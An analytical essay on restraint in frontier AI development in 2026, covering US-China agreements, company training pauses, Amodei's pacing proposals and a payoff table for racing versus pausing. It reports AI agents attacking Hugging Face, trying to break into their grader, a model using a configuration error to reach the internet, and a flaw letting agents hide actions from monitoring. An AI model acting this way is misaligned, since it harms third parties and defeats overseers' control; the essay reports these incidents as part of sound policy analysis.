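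A ban on one narrow practice would be easier to explain. The best current candidate is Trump and Xi's understanding that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. People can picture a machine deciding to kill, and some objections to landmines were about just that. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has said which actions count as major, and outsiders cannot tell from a bombed building whether a person approved the strike. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the United States announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

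Even if that rule became as widely accepted as the ban on landmines, it would leave every country free to train any model. A limit on general capability would reduce the danger more, but violating it would give the public much less to condemn. Narrow bans could still be worth having and might accustom governments to cooperating on AI, but they should not count as evidence that a stigma against frontier development is forming.

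The effect of stigma also depends on who makes the accusation. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called in September for slower development, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto Romero, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Critics in the United States were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Xi has offered developing countries help with open-source AI, so they might see an American campaign against Chinese models as an attempt to keep the technology from them.

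Praise may spread good practices among companies more easily. In a second essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. This resembles the early landmine campaign, when governments liked to be known for acting first. The recruiting effect depends on companies competing for the same staff, so it would reach Meta much more easily than a Chinese military laboratory. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that a company has to stay near the front of the race to set such an example, and that staying there encourages others to race too.

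### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The New Indian Express reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found the agents had also tried to break into the program grading them. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic, which had had incidents of its own, said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

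OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training on 1 October.

Neither company made its pause conditional on what its rivals did. OpenAI resumed training when it was satisfied with its own defences. Its pause would also have been hard for a rival to match, because it resumed on 1 October but did not report this until 23 October. A competitor that had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on that report, would have stayed paused about three weeks longer than OpenAI.

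In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for something closer to mutual restraint, writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

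Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed with Amodei about pacing and matched that commitment. Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. His position resembles that of a government that rejects the landmine treaty but keeps an export moratorium.

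| Step | Who took or proposed it | Conditional on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training after incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| Outside evaluators with an employee's access | Anthropic | No |
| The same access for evaluators | OpenAI | Not formally, but it followed Anthropic's pledge |
| Agreed limits on the rate of progress | Proposed by Amodei | Yes, and companies would need an exemption from antitrust law |
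| A slowdown that includes China | Proposed by Amodei | Yes |

Companies acting on their own gave up a few weeks of training or some privacy. The proposals that would slow AI development for longer all depend on what rivals do. We would expect this pattern if each company feared falling behind, and it makes the pauses weak evidence that the industry could sustain a long halt. The pauses do suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect a delay of a few weeks to be fatal.

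The evaluators may matter more than the pauses because they can find problems that satellites cannot. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs. Evaluators need a company's consent to do this work, so they can help developers who want to reassure each other but cannot reveal much about one that refuses.

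### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to establish a separate dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

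Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides reached the understanding on military AI at the Shenzhen meeting nine days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control.

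By early December there was no public report that anyone had tried the incident channel or that officials had exchanged testing methods. The two governments had agreed to talk and promised to warn each other of accidents, but they had not agreed to slow anything down. They had also reached an understanding about weapons but had not yet explained it.

Trump's statements on regulating AI differ. In September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he told other leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Soon afterwards he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. A Chinese official would struggle to tell from these statements what restraint the United States would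 offer in return for China's.

The incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, China might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Regular reports of accidents might also give each government a more realistic idea of the danger, though a government embarrassed by an accident would be tempted to keep quiet.

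### Whether fear of accidents could sustain restraint

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, have modelled a race between two powers. According to The New Indian Express, the result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how sure the powers are that there is anything to win.

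A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the fear of disaster matters so much. Suppose a power gains 10 if it wins the race and loses 10 if its rival wins. If only one power races, it wins, but there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that harms both equally. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster rises to 8 per cent. The table gives one power's expected payoff for three possible losses from a disaster.

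| Cost of disaster | Both pause | Race alone | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | −15 | −8 |
| 250 | 0 | −2.5 | −22.5 | −20 |
| 400 | 0 | −10 | −30 | −32 |

If the loss from a disaster would be 100, each power does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with −8. If the loss would be 250, each power does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Restraint is then possible, but only if each can trust or check the other. If the loss would be 400, a power does better by pausing even if its rival races.

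The powers may also disagree about the danger. In the Leuven model, as The New Indian Express describes it, if the leader rates the harm from a catastrophe at 400 and its rival rates it at 100, the leader pauses and the rival races to overtake it. This situation ends when the rival comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. The newspaper therefore criticises Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chip controls and one sentence to sharing information with China about incidents.

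People who think restraint could last emphasise that an AI disaster would harm its makers too, whereas an army that lays mines mostly expects them to harm others. Scher and colleagues expect governments to join an agreement once they understand the risks. Amodei claims less, arguing that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could prompt restraint on AI, as the discovery of the ozone hole did on CFCs.

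The opposing view is that the prize is too large for mutual restraint to work. Trump said after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins." If winning is worth 30 in the example instead of 10, racing alone is worthwhile unless the loss from a disaster would exceed 600. Romero concludes that technology executives' worries will not persuade either Trump or Xi to give up the race.

The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. A country that resumed nuclear testing would need years to turn the results into new warheads, giving its rivals time to respond. Amodei warns that AI is beginning to help build its own successors, so a developer that secretly broke an agreement might get further ahead every month. In the earlier three-power testing example, a power that would gain 3 by cheating was deterred if the chance of detection was above 75 per cent. If it would gain 10, the chance would have to be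 above 91 per cent, and no one can promise that for a hidden data centre.

Both views fit some of what happened in 2026. Accidents made companies stop, at least briefly, and the attack by OpenAI's agents helped persuade the head of a rival company to call for a slowdown. But no company is known to have stopped training because a rival had stopped, which would be much better evidence of mutual restraint. Governments can also respond to the same danger by trying to stay ahead. Bessent said in November that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.
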